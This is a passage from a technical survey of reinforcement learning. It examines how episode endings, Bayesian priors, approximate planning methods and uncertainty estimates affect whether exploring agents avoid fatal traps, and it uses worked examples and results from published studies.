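The algorithm can also ask a very large number of questions. Ignoring constants, the limit over a million steps is about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, and about 530,000 if it takes ten. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. Plaut and colleagues say it isn't ready for practical use.

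They are also interested in agents that learn caution without a mentor, although their model doesn't cover learning from bad but survivable experiences. For example, a person who recovers from food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards, and wild rats can learn the same way from their small samples.

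## Does ending the episode at death make a curious agent careful?

Most curious agents have no mentor to warn them. They practise in simulators, where they can die thousands of times and start again. Training usually consists of *episodes*, each of which ends with an event such as a fall, a win or a time limit. A *reset* then puts the agent back at a starting state. A state that ends the episode is a *terminal state*, and by convention everything after it has a value of zero.

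The convention appears in the target towards which the agent moves its value estimate after each step:

target = r, if the episode has ended

target = r + γ v(next state), otherwise

Ending the episode at death can penalize dying even when the reward contains no explicit penalty. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that would otherwise earn +1 per step forever loses 10 in discounted future reward when it dies. If it would otherwise earn −1 per step, it gains 10 by dying because it avoids a future worth −10.

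Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain death, provided it has an alternative worth more than zero. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the same agent takes such an action as soon as one is available. The value of death stays at zero when a designer shifts the other rewards.

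Earlier, subtracting 2 from every reward left the best policy in the corridor example unchanged, because the agent couldn't end the episode early. If the bad corridor instead kills the agent and ends the episode, the subtraction lowers the value of the room from 10 to −10 but leaves the value of death at 0, so an agent certain that the corridor is deadly now walks in.

A penalty meant to keep an agent alive can have the opposite effect. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier fear signal in a simulated street where death ends the episode without any feedback. The signal was always at least slightly negative, so each step the agent stayed alive added a penalty. Agents with this signal lasted about 61 steps on average, compared with 115 for agents without it.

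Positive rewards can cause the reverse problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that an agent copying an expert may keep looping to collect more reward instead of finishing the task. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) replaces the automatic zero after the episode ends with a learned reward. The agent learns this reward by comparing its behaviour with the expert's.

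### Curiosity without a death signal

The usual exploration bonuses are never negative, so ending the episode at death gives a curious agent a reason to stay alive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) wanted to find out what curiosity could do by itself, so they trained agents with prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Ending episodes at death would have undermined this test by giving the agents a hint about the task. In *Breakout*, for example, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, an agent can score well when its only reward is +1 for every step it stays alive.

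Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal at death. The agents' returns therefore included rewards from the next game, and death became an ordinary transition between states.

The agents still avoided dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it offered little reward. In *Breakout*, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated during play, but losing all lives brings back the familiar full wall. Agents with one version of the bonus collected more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although they never received points as a reward.

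If boredom is what deters the agent, how strongly it does so depends on where the agent restarts. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent earns a novelty reward of 1 per step at the edge of the region it has explored, earns nothing in familiar places, and never runs out of new things to see. Staying at the edge is then worth 10.

| What happens at death | Value afterwards | Cost of dying |
|---|---|---|
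| The episode ends and later rewards don't count | 0 | 10 |
| The agent restarts 20 steps from the edge | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| The agent restarts 3 steps from the edge | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| The agent restarts in a new, unexplored level | 10 | 0 |

When the agent gets a new level after each death, it has no reason to stay alive. It would die on purpose if dying also earned it a novelty bonus.

Erasing the agent's record of visited states when an episode ends could also remove the deterrent. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) uses an *episodic* count bonus, which counts visits only within the current episode, so even the starting state is new again after a reset. If an agent with this kind of bonus had returns that continued past death, it would earn the bonus again for familiar states after restarting.

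### Novelty returns that continue after game over

Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues argued in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that ending novelty returns at death can make an agent too cautious. They imagine a player, Alice, considering a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. Suppose she has a 30 per cent chance of success, the room is worth 30 in novelty, and playing safe is worth 10. If the return ends at game over, the manoeuvre is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 on average, so she plays safe. If she can start again and a new game is worth 8, the manoeuvre is worth 9 + 0.7 × 8 = 14.6, so she tries it.

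Letting game points continue in the same way would create a loophole. The agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose deliberately and repeat this forever. Burda and colleagues therefore estimated two values and added them:

V = V(game) + V(novelty)

The game value stopped at game over, while the novelty value continued into the next game.

In tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms, agents rewarded only for novelty explored more rooms and scored higher when their novelty returns continued after game over. In the best setting, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. When the agents were also rewarded with game points, continuing the novelty returns still increased the number of rooms they explored but made little difference to their average score. Continuing the returns clearly helped exploration, but the evidence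 that it helped the agents play better is weak.

These agents also developed a habit that Burda and colleagues call "dancing with skulls". Once they had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Losing a life could also produce a spike in the bonus, and only losing the last life ended the episode. A boring restart may therefore discourage an agent from losing the game without discouraging it from playing close to danger.

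### Running out of time

Many episodes end only because time is up. A robot that is walking well at the time limit hasn't died, but a program that treats every ending alike gives the robot's future a value of zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the task really lasts for a fixed time, later rewards don't count, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit is only there to make training more varied, the agent should still include the estimated value of the next state when time runs out, and use zero only when the environment itself ends the episode.

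A real deadline can make recklessness the best policy. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can wait and get no reward, or get a reward of 1 by jumping into a trap that then gives it −1 per step. With a discount of 0.9 and no deadline, jumping is worth 1 − 9 = −8. If the episode ends straight after the jump, jumping is worth 1, so the best policy with a deadline is to wait until the last step and then jump.

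Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When its input included the remaining time, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, a "photo finish" that would have ended in a fall. When they trained the robot in short episodes but treated the time limit as an interruption, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

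*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this treatment of time limits as standard practice. It also uses a partial ending to discourage the agent from breaking safety rules. After a violation, the simulation continues, but the algorithm multiplies the value of everything that follows by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.6 turns a future worth 10 into one worth 6. Like ending the episode, such a factor by itself deters the agent only if the agent's future has a positive value.

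### When rewards continue after a fall

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured how much the ending rule affects behaviour. They trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible. When a robot was about to fall, the simulator reset it and gave a penalty of 10. The algorithm counted rewards only up to the reset in the episodic version, but also counted later rewards in the continuing version. The table shows results for a humanoid robot over 10,000 steps after training with each of four standard algorithms.

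| Algorithm | Resets, episodic | Resets, continuing | Reward per step, episodic | Reward per step, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 43.6 | 330.9 | 5.68 | 6.12 |
| TD3 | 0.4 | 111.6 | 5.67 | 7.92 |
| SAC | 1.4 | 163.5 | 6.16 | 8.01 |
| PPO | 66.0 | 171.5 | 5.30 | 7.65 |

With SAC, the robot needed more than a hundred times as many resets when rewards after a reset counted, and it still earned more. The robot trained in episodes looked careful mainly because a fall ended all its rewards. These agents had no exploration bonus, so curiosity doesn't explain the difference, but a curious agent's novelty returns can also either end at a fall or continue after it, with the same effect. An agent that seems cautious in one simulator may therefore become reckless if it keeps learning under rules that count rewards after a reset.

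An explicit penalty for resets can restore the caution. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100 in the continuing version, SAC's resets on the humanoid fell from 215 to about 2, with almost no loss of reward apart from the penalties. The change didn't help on a two-legged walker, where SAC's average number of resets rose from 76 to 198, though the margin of error was very wide.

A designer can also keep the hidden penalty without resetting the world. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a wheeled robot a penalty of 10 for each collision and set the value of what followed to zero, but let it continue from where it was until its second collision. The robot got more practice near obstacles, and its success rate rose from 93 to 96 per cent on the training map and from 74 to 80 per cent on a new one, where any collision counted as failure.

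### Learning without resets

Resets also help agents learn by getting them out of bad situations. Wan and colleagues removed resets from five tasks in which the robot could, in principle, recover from any mistake. The algorithms generally did much worse than they did with occasional random resets to the start. On a swimming task, SAC's advantage over random behaviour was about 15 times as large with resets, which kept the swimmer in a manageable range of positions. On another task, resets freed a humanoid that was stuck in a poor position.

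*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) studies the rescue effect separately from the penalty. Its agents return to the start at random during training without any change to their value estimates, and this can speed up learning.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, agents without resets tended to end up in traps. In one task, a robot arm moves objects to targets on a table. As the targets got closer to the edge, the share of runs in which the arm lost the object for good rose from 10 to 95 per cent without resets, but stayed at zero with them. Adding a shelf within the arm's reach eliminated permanent losses, although objects left the table just as often. One planning method did better on a simpler task. It sometimes fell into the trap while exploring, but eventually learned to cross it fast enough to escape.

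Robots can learn to do some of the resetting themselves. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to bring the robot back to the start, and abandons an attempt if it predicts the robot can't return. But in *CRONOS* (2026), a set of robot manipulation tasks, learned resets weren't enough, because the robot could also get stuck while practising them. Only methods that forcibly reset every unrecoverable scene kept improving as the number of resets increased.

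With a real robot, somebody has to pick up a dropped object or repair a broken arm. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) points out that earlier methods limited human interventions but didn't account for all the robot time, wear and human attention that each practice attempt takes. An agent trained in a simulator that resets automatically has no reason to avoid needing a reset unless the designer adds a penalty for resets to its reward.

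### Only one life

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced *single-life reinforcement learning* in *You Only Live Once*. In this setup, an agent has one long attempt at a task in an unfamiliar setting. Their example is a robot that must retrieve something from a collapsed building it knew before the disaster. But they assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, so it has no risk of death.

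Even so, agents designed for episodic learning struggled to recover from unfamiliar states. Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE, rewards the agent for reaching states that resemble the most valuable ones in its earlier experience, which is almost the opposite of a novelty bonus. QWALE made agents 20 to 60 per cent more successful than the alternatives on four simulated tasks.

An agent that can really die has a further problem, because it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that surviving a risky action makes a Bayesian agent more confident that the action is safe, even if the danger is real. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain jump is harmless and a 50 per cent chance that it kills one time in ten. After surviving 20 jumps, the agent puts the chance that the jump is dangerous at 11 per cent. If it never jumps, its estimate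 stays at 50 per cent, because surviving elsewhere gives no evidence about the jump.

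## Does an ideal Bayesian learner become cautious without a danger term?

An agent can't learn from its own death, so whatever prevents a fatal mistake has to work beforehand. Foresight might be enough. A *Bayesian* agent gives a probability to each environment it could be in and revises these probabilities as it gathers evidence. An ideal one also foresees how new evidence would change its beliefs, so it can work out what a piece of information is worth before acting to get it.

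### Beliefs as part of the state

A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* is a decision problem whose state includes the agent's beliefs. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) credits it to Michael Duff in 2002, though the underlying idea dates from the 1950s. Each state has two parts, the agent's situation s and its beliefs b, and an action can change both. The value of a state is

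V(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a, b) + γ E V(s′, b′) ]

R is the reward the agent expects from action a under its current beliefs. E averages over everything that might happen next, and b′ is what the agent will believe after seeing what happens. The equation contains no exploration bonus, so information raises the value only if it will help the agent choose better later.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) splits this value into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent's situation would be worth under its initial beliefs, and the *value of information* is the increase due to what it has learned since. Watching a television that flips channels at random gives an agent a lot of information that has no value. In the paper's main example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21. Crawling to the next bush carries a penalty of 5, and there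 is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. A patient caterpillar should check the bush, because it can stay there if the food is better and otherwise go back to the weed permanently. An impatient one should stay on the weed and eat, so it never learns what was in the bush.

### Two corridors and a window

In the corridor example, staying in the room is worth 10. If the agent can leave a bad corridor after one step without reward, going in is worth more than 10 as long as q is below 10/11.

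An agent that ignores future learning is much more cautious. If it plans as if every step in the corridor gave the average reward of the two cases, 2(1 − q), it goes in only when q is below 0.5. At q = 0.7, it values a visit at 9.6, while the ideal agent values it at 12.3. The ideal agent gains the extra 2.7 because it can stay if the corridor is good and leave if it is bad.

If the bad corridor is a trap, both agents value going in at 20(1 − q), and both enter only if q is below 0.5. The ideal agent still learns in one step which corridor it is in, but it can no longer act on what it learns. Its threshold therefore falls from 0.91 for a recoverable corridor to 0.5 for a trap, without any danger term. The gap widens as the agent becomes more patient. With a discount of 0.99, the threshold for the recoverable corridor rises to 0.99, while the threshold for the trap stays at 0.5.

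The ideal agent also looks before it acts. Suppose it can spend one step without reward looking through a window that shows what the corridor is like. The table gives the value of each choice at q = 0.3.

| | Stay | Go straight in | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad corridor costs one step | 10 | 16.7 | 15.3 |
| Bad corridor is a trap | 10 | 14 | 15.3 |

If the agent can come back, going in is the best way to find out what is inside whenever q is below 10/11. If it can't come back, it looks before going in whenever q is between about 0.18 and 0.89. Most people would call looking first caution, and it comes entirely from planning.

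But without a window, the same agent is still risk-neutral and enters at q = 0.4. A designer who finds that reckless can change the criterion. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) do this in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* by planning for the worst outcomes instead of the average.

### The fox and the badgers

Foresight can also leave an agent too pessimistic. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, imagine a fox that comes across burrows one at a time. Each burrow contains either a rabbit, which gives a reward of 1, or a badger, which injures the fox but never kills it and gives a reward of −1. Walking away gives 0. The average reward for digging is 0.5 in a good environment, where one burrow in four has a badger, and −0.5 in a bad environment, where three in four do.

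The fox doesn't know which of the two environments it lives in, but it correctly starts out thinking they are equally likely. It has a 5 per cent chance of dying of other causes at each step, so its discount factor is 0.95.

Each badger triples the odds that the environment is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. If the fox were going to meet only one burrow, it should dig when the probability of a bad environment is below 0.5. Because it will probably meet many more, the best rule is to keep digging until that probability passes about 0.88. After one badger, the probability is 0.75. The next dig will lose 0.25 on average, but the fox might discover that the environment is good, and this makes digging worth about 1.06 over the fox's lifetime. Once the fox has found two more badgers than rabbits, the probability is 0.9 and it stops digging.

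Among foxes that live long enough to meet 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of those in the good environment wrongly believe it is probably bad. Only 0.2 per cent of those in the bad environment make the opposite mistake. The larger figure follows from the stopping rule. When one in four burrows holds a badger, the chance that badgers ever get two ahead of rabbits is (1/3)², or one in nine.

The pessimistic mistake lasts for the same reason that underestimates do in the argument for optimism. A fox that walks away learns nothing more, so its estimate stays at 0.9 for life, whereas a fox that is too optimistic soon learns from the badgers that its estimate is wrong.

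These foxes are following the best possible rule, and nine out of ten of those that give up are right to do so. If they all waited to give up until they had found three more badgers than rabbits, the share of wrongly pessimistic foxes in the good environment would fall to about 3.7 per cent. But the average lifetime payoff over both environments would also fall, from 3.67 to 3.61, because the extra injuries in the bad environment would lower it slightly more than the corrected mistakes would raise it.

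The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Meacham and Bergstrom varied how common badgers were in each environment, and false pessimism was the more common mistake in over 93 per cent of the combinations. It also became more common as badgers did more harm. In another version, the fox can listen at the burrow but has to learn how well noise distinguishes badgers from rabbits. Listening gives it a little information even when it doesn't dig, so it no longer gets stuck forever. After 20 burrows, 8.8 per cent of foxes in the good environment were still too pessimistic, while 4.5 per cent of those in the bad environment were too optimistic.

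Meacham and Bergstrom suggest that some human anxiety arises in this way, which would explain why therapists have success exposing people to what they fear. Their evidence is a model, but experiments with people give it some support. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a rigged start meant to make one bag look better. The false impression didn't last when draws could only win points or do nothing, but it showed signs of lasting when they could only lose points or do nothing.

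The fox's reasoning doesn't predict this difference, because subtracting the same amount from every outcome doesn't change which bag is better or how much the player can learn by trying either one. People may therefore be doing more than comparing expected rewards when they face losses. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two settings were separate experiments.

### Caution is only as good as the prior

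Meacham and Bergstrom give every fox the correct prior and make badgers survivable, and both assumptions matter. If a fox in the bad environment starts out 99 per cent sure that it is in the good one, it will stop only after finding seven more badgers than rabbits, which takes about 14 burrows on average. The badgers harm the fox, but it survives them and learns that the environment is bad.

An agent can't learn this from the corridor. With a prior of q = 0.01, it values the door at 19.8 and walks in. If nine in ten such corridors are traps, it is ruined nine times in ten, even though it planned perfectly given its beliefs. An agent that gives traps zero probability can't correct this even if it survives to see evidence of one, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the probabilities the agent already has. In Kosoy's pair of environments, where the safe action in one is the trap in the other,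 an agent with equal belief in both has no reason to prefer either action, however well it plans.

A prior can also contain far too much danger. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, the idealised Bayesian planner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. They construct a *dogmatic prior* that can make it follow almost any rule of behaviour, however bad:

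1. Choose a rule, such as "never open a door".
2. Give a high probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys, and gives it zero reward forever once it disobeys.
3. Spread the remaining probability over all the other worlds.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent gives this hell a probability of 10/11. Disobeying is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it earns the maximum reward in every other world. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.1. While it obeys, the probability of hell stays at 10/11, because worlds with and without this hell look identical until the agent disobeys.

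Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, discussed earlier, is safe because it considers the same kind of imagined world, one that matches the real world until something unprecedented happens. Taking such a world seriously can protect an agent from a real cliff or keep it from ever opening a harmless door. In both cases the agent avoids the action that would test its belief, so it can never learn from its own experience whether the danger is real.

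### What gets lost in approximation

An ideal planner has to consider every possible sequence of actions and outcomes, and what it would believe after each. The number of these combinations grows exponentially, as Rigter and colleagues note. With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are over a billion sequences ten steps long. The fox's problem is easy only because a single probability sums up everything the fox has learned. In larger problems, designers have to approximate, and some approximations drop the part of the calculation that made the agent careful.

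In **posterior sampling**, also called Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that environment were certainly the true one, and then draws again. This avoids planning over beliefs. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes the version for slot machines, where the agent draws an average payout for each machine and plays the machine with the highest.

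In the corridor example, an agent that draws the good corridor goes in. At q = 0.9, when an ideal planner would stay out, each draw has a 10 per cent chance of sending the agent through the door. Its beliefs don't change while it waits in the room, so after 22 draws it has about a 90 per cent chance of having gone in. The agent would go in just as often if the trap were worth −1,000, because it ignores the trap whenever it draws the good corridor.

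Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that posterior sampling is asymptotically optimal, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem about destruction covers it. Posterior sampling can also explore too much when nothing is dangerous. Suppose one machine always pays 0.99, and one of 100 others always pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 plays, the ideal planner stays with the safe machine and earns 1 less than the best machine would have paid, while posterior sampling keeps looking for the better machine and earns about 50 less.

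*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration of this kind as a remedy for dogmatic priors. This does overcome them, but it makes the agent test well-founded beliefs about danger along with baseless ones. Kosoy's agent also samples hypotheses, but it defers to its adviser when an action might be unsafe. That check is a danger term in its decision rule, and it restores some of the caution that sampling removed.

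Agents with **added bonuses** lose caution for a different reason. *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the *Bayesian Exploration Bonus* (BEB), in which the agent averages its possible environments into one model, adds β/n to the reward for anything it has observed n times, and plans in that model. Suppose the agent treats the corridor as a single entry and gives its prior the weight of one observation. With a β of 0.82, it then enters a recoverable corridor whenever q is below 10/11, as the ideal planner does. But it uses the same threshold when the bad corridor is a trap, because the bonus depends only on how often the agent has been there, so the agent is rewarded even for information it will never be able to use.

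| Method | Enters if a bad corridor costs one step | Enters if a bad corridor is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian planning | q below 0.91 | q below 0.5 |
| Average model, no bonus | q below 0.5 | q below 0.5 |
| Average model with BEB, β = 0.82 | q below 0.91 | q below 0.91 |
| Posterior sampling | Sooner or later, at any q below 1 | Sooner or later, at any q below 1 |

According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), BEB is guaranteed to perform close to the ideal Bayesian planner on all but a limited number of steps. Its bonus can fade faster than the usual 1/√n because BEB only has to come close to that planner, which may itself never find the truly best policy. But a single bad step is enough to enter a trap, and an agent stuck in one still meets the guarantee, as it does with R-MAX. Bonuses for information gain have a similar weakness. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration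 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that they fade and leave the agent with the right values, but only in the long run, which is too late for an agent already in a trap.

**Tree search** keeps more of the ideal planner's caution. The agent simulates possible futures, including how its beliefs would change in each, and concentrates on the promising ones. *Learning is planning* (2012) applies this method to Bayesian learning. Because the simulations continue after the agent enters a trap, they account for its inability to use what it learned there. But a search can miss rare dangers. If a trap has a probability of one in a thousand, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of 100 independent simulations will include it. Missing the trap matters far more if the agent would lose a million units of reward there than if it would lose 10.

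In **meta-learning**, a neural network trains in many different environments and learns a general way of learning. As Lidayan and colleagues explain, the training environments act as its prior. Unlike an individual agent's experience, training can include thousands of deaths and adjust the network in response. In principle, the network can therefore be cautious about fatal dangers from the moment it is deployed.

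But the network can lose that wariness in two ways. If one environment in 10,000 contains a trap and the network trains in 1,000, it has about a 90 per cent chance of never meeting one. And if designers score the network only on its performance after a practice period with resets, deaths during that period don't lower its score. A network trained on enough traps and scored on all the reward it earns while learning should avoid both problems and approach the ideal planner. Lidayan and colleagues tested meta-learning on slot machines, where no mistake is permanent, so their results don't show whether caution survives in practice.

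### What an inborn prior supplies

A penalty for ending up in a trap can't replace a prior. The agent multiplies the penalty by the probability of the trap, so an agent that considers traps impossible will ignore a penalty of any size. The reward only determines how bad an outcome is, whereas an inborn prior gives the agent beliefs about how likely the outcome is and which signs predict it, before the agent has met it. Shen et al. use a model of mice to estimate such beliefs from behaviour.

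A designer could instead put the warning in the reward, by penalising the agent for entering any dark corridor. This works without a prior about traps, but the penalty does not change with evidence. When a window is available, an agent that believes 80 per cent of dark corridors are traps values looking through it at 10.8, slightly more than staying in the room. If it sees that the corridor is good, it goes in and collects the 20. An agent with an entry penalty of 12 values the same corridor at 8 even when it knows the corridor is safe, so it stays in the room.

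It is better to put knowledge of danger in the prior if the agent can represent that prior and plan with it. Lidayan and colleagues point out that building such knowledge into a neural network before training can be difficult. They interpret several common penalties as substitutes, including one that discourages a robot from bending its joints too far. These penalties correct initial estimates that are too optimistic about risky states. A penalty for surprise can do the same where unpredictable things are dangerous, but in a safe environment it can lead the agent to stare at a wall to avoid surprise.

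An ideal Bayesian learner with a good prior therefore doesn't need a danger term to be careful about traps, unless its designer wants it to be more cautious than a risk-neutral agent. Real agents plan approximately and often have poor priors, so they may still need one.

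## Should an agent treat ignorance and randomness differently?

Most agents can't plan over their beliefs, so they use a measure of uncertainty to decide what to explore. That measure can mislead them if it mixes epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) with aleatoric uncertainty (chance).

### The noisy television

Suppose a curious agent in a maze finds a television that shows a black screen (0) or a white screen (1) at random. The agent's reward is the square of its prediction error. Its best prediction is 0.5, so it gets a reward of 0.25 at every step, forever. A new room gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, and the reward halves with each later visit as the agent learns what is there. After two visits, the room gives no more reward than the television. With a discount of 0.9, the agent won't leave the television for a new room ten familiar steps away, because it would lose about 1.6 in reward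 during the walk and the room would add less than 0.4.

Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem*, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already recognised it in 1991. A curious agent that predicts only what it can control ignores a television it can't operate. But Burda and colleagues put an agent in a 3D maze with a television it could operate, and showed that it can reward itself by using the television without making any progress.

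The problem also arises in ordinary games. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from *Bank Heist*, an Atari game about a getaway car in a maze. Leaving the maze and coming back moves the banks to random places, and the player can drop dynamite that explodes at an unpredictable time. A curious agent learned to drive in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite. It scored highly because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it explored much less of the maze.

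### Splitting the variance

An agent can separate ignorance from chance if it has several models of the environment that all fit its experience. The variance of its predictions then splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average of the models' own variances + variance of the models' averages

The table shows four slot machines and an agent that assigns equal probability to two models. Each model predicts an average payout and a variance for each machine. Those variances measure the predicted noise in the payouts (aleatoric uncertainty), while the variance of the two predicted averages measures how much the models differ (epistemic uncertainty).

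| Machine | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average noise | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5, variance 0 | 5, variance 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy | 5, variance 9 | 5, variance 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| New | 2, variance 0 | 8, variance 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| New and noisy | 2, variance 4 | 8, variance 6 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

For the new machine, the two averages are each 3 away from the overall average of 5, so their variance is 9. An agent that looks only at the total variance can't tell this machine from the noisy one. But one play of the new machine shows which model is right and removes all the uncertainty, while a thousand plays of the noisy machine remove none.

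The same split applies to the corridor example. If the probability q of a trap is 0.3, the return from going in has a variance of 84, which comes entirely from the difference between a model with a good corridor and a model with a bad one. If the floor instead gave way at random under 30 per cent of visitors, the variance would still be 84, but it would all be noise.

### Estimating what the agent doesn't know

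A common approach is to train an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that start from different random weights. In a *bootstrapped* ensemble, each network also learns from its own random resample of the agent's data. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where the agent has plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so their variance can serve as an exploration bonus. Ian Osband and colleagues applied this idea to value estimates in 2016, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues to predictions of the next observation in 2019.

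An ensemble can overestimate or underestimate ignorance. If each network has averaged n payouts from the noisy machine, their averages still differ with a variance of about 9/n. The agent is drawn to the machine's noise for a while, until this variance shrinks. It is about 1 after nine plays and 0.1 after ninety. Networks of the same design can also generalise in the same wrong way. If they have all learned from solid floors, they may all predict that the floor of a dark corridor is solid. The agent then gets neither a bonus for going in nor a warning to stay out.

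A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Drawing the weights at random gives a different model each time, so the network acts like a very large ensemble. In 2018, Stefan Depeweg and colleagues separated the two kinds of uncertainty by adding a random input that represents chance. Varying this input with the weights fixed measures noise, and varying the weights measures ignorance. With little data, a surprising result can often be explained by either noise or ignorance, so the split depends heavily on the network's prior. Hou, An and Du write in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) that Bayesian methods are also computationally demanding and hard to scale up to camera images.

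*Distributional* methods predict the range of possible returns as well as the average. A single network's range isn't enough, because even a network with little training outputs one, and it may have nothing to do with the real odds. In 2019, William Clements and colleagues separated the two kinds of uncertainty in predicted returns. Suppose one network puts the low, middle and high returns of an action at 8, 10 and 12, and another puts them at 18, 20 and 22. The spread within each list reflects noise, and the gap of 10 between the lists reflects ignorance. As with any ensemble, the gap disappears if the networks share a mistake.

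### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues avoid the cost of an ensemble by training one network with two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and an estimate σ² of how noisy that observation will be. The curiosity reward is

reward = (prediction error)² − η σ²

where η sets how much of the noise to subtract. In its simplest form, training minimises (prediction error)²/σ² + log σ². A high noise estimate makes errors count for less but increases the logarithm, so the best estimate is the average squared error that remains.

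On the noisy machine, the squared error averages 9. Once the network has learned this, an η of 1 makes the average reward zero. With an η of 2, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues used in some games, the average reward is −9, so the agent avoids the noise instead of ignoring it. But before the network has learned about the noise, σ² may be only 1, and with an η of 1 the average reward is then 8. On the new machine, the network can make the opposite mistake and attribute its early errors to noise. It then subtracts them from the reward, and the agent stops exploring something it could easily have learned.

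Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random numbers. An agent with ordinary prediction-error curiosity visited far fewer places as a result, but the noise barely affected the agent that subtracted it. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, with an extra action that replaced the screen with random photographs, noise subtraction also beat random network distillation, which can get stuck if there are enough new pictures. Without the photographs, random network distillation did better.

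Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that noise estimates may be unreliable in situations unlike the training data. The curiosity reward can therefore become less accurate as the agent moves into less familiar situations, where exploration depends on it most.

### Comparing the estimators

Hou and colleagues reward learning progress, the recent fall in prediction error, instead of estimating noise. Learning progress is zero on average for pure noise. One network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is how far the current error falls below that prediction, on a logarithmic scale. The second network averages out chance variation in the errors. Hou and colleagues prove that comparing two single errors can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

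One of their tests used pairs of handwritten digits. Each pair was either a 0 followed by the same image again or a 1 followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The learning-progress reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair in about 150 steps. The noise-subtraction reward took about 400 steps to do so, and until then it was higher for the random pairs.

In another test, an agent drove a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

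| Source of curiosity | Cells reached without noise (%) | Cells reached with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Prediction error on controllable features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

Learning progress suffered least from the noise, but the ensemble explored more when there was no noise. With noise, the difference between them was within the margin of error over five runs. Noise subtraction did badly even without noise, so its large drop is weak evidence of how well it filters noise. The researchers were also testing their own method against other people's, and such comparisons depend on how carefully they tune each one.

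For a cautious agent, it also matters when the estimate becomes available. An agent can calculate an ensemble's disagreement about a corridor before entering it, but can calculate its prediction error or learning progress only afterwards.

### When the unknown may be lethal

Designers often recommend seeking epistemic uncertainty and avoiding aleatoric uncertainty. One simple version is

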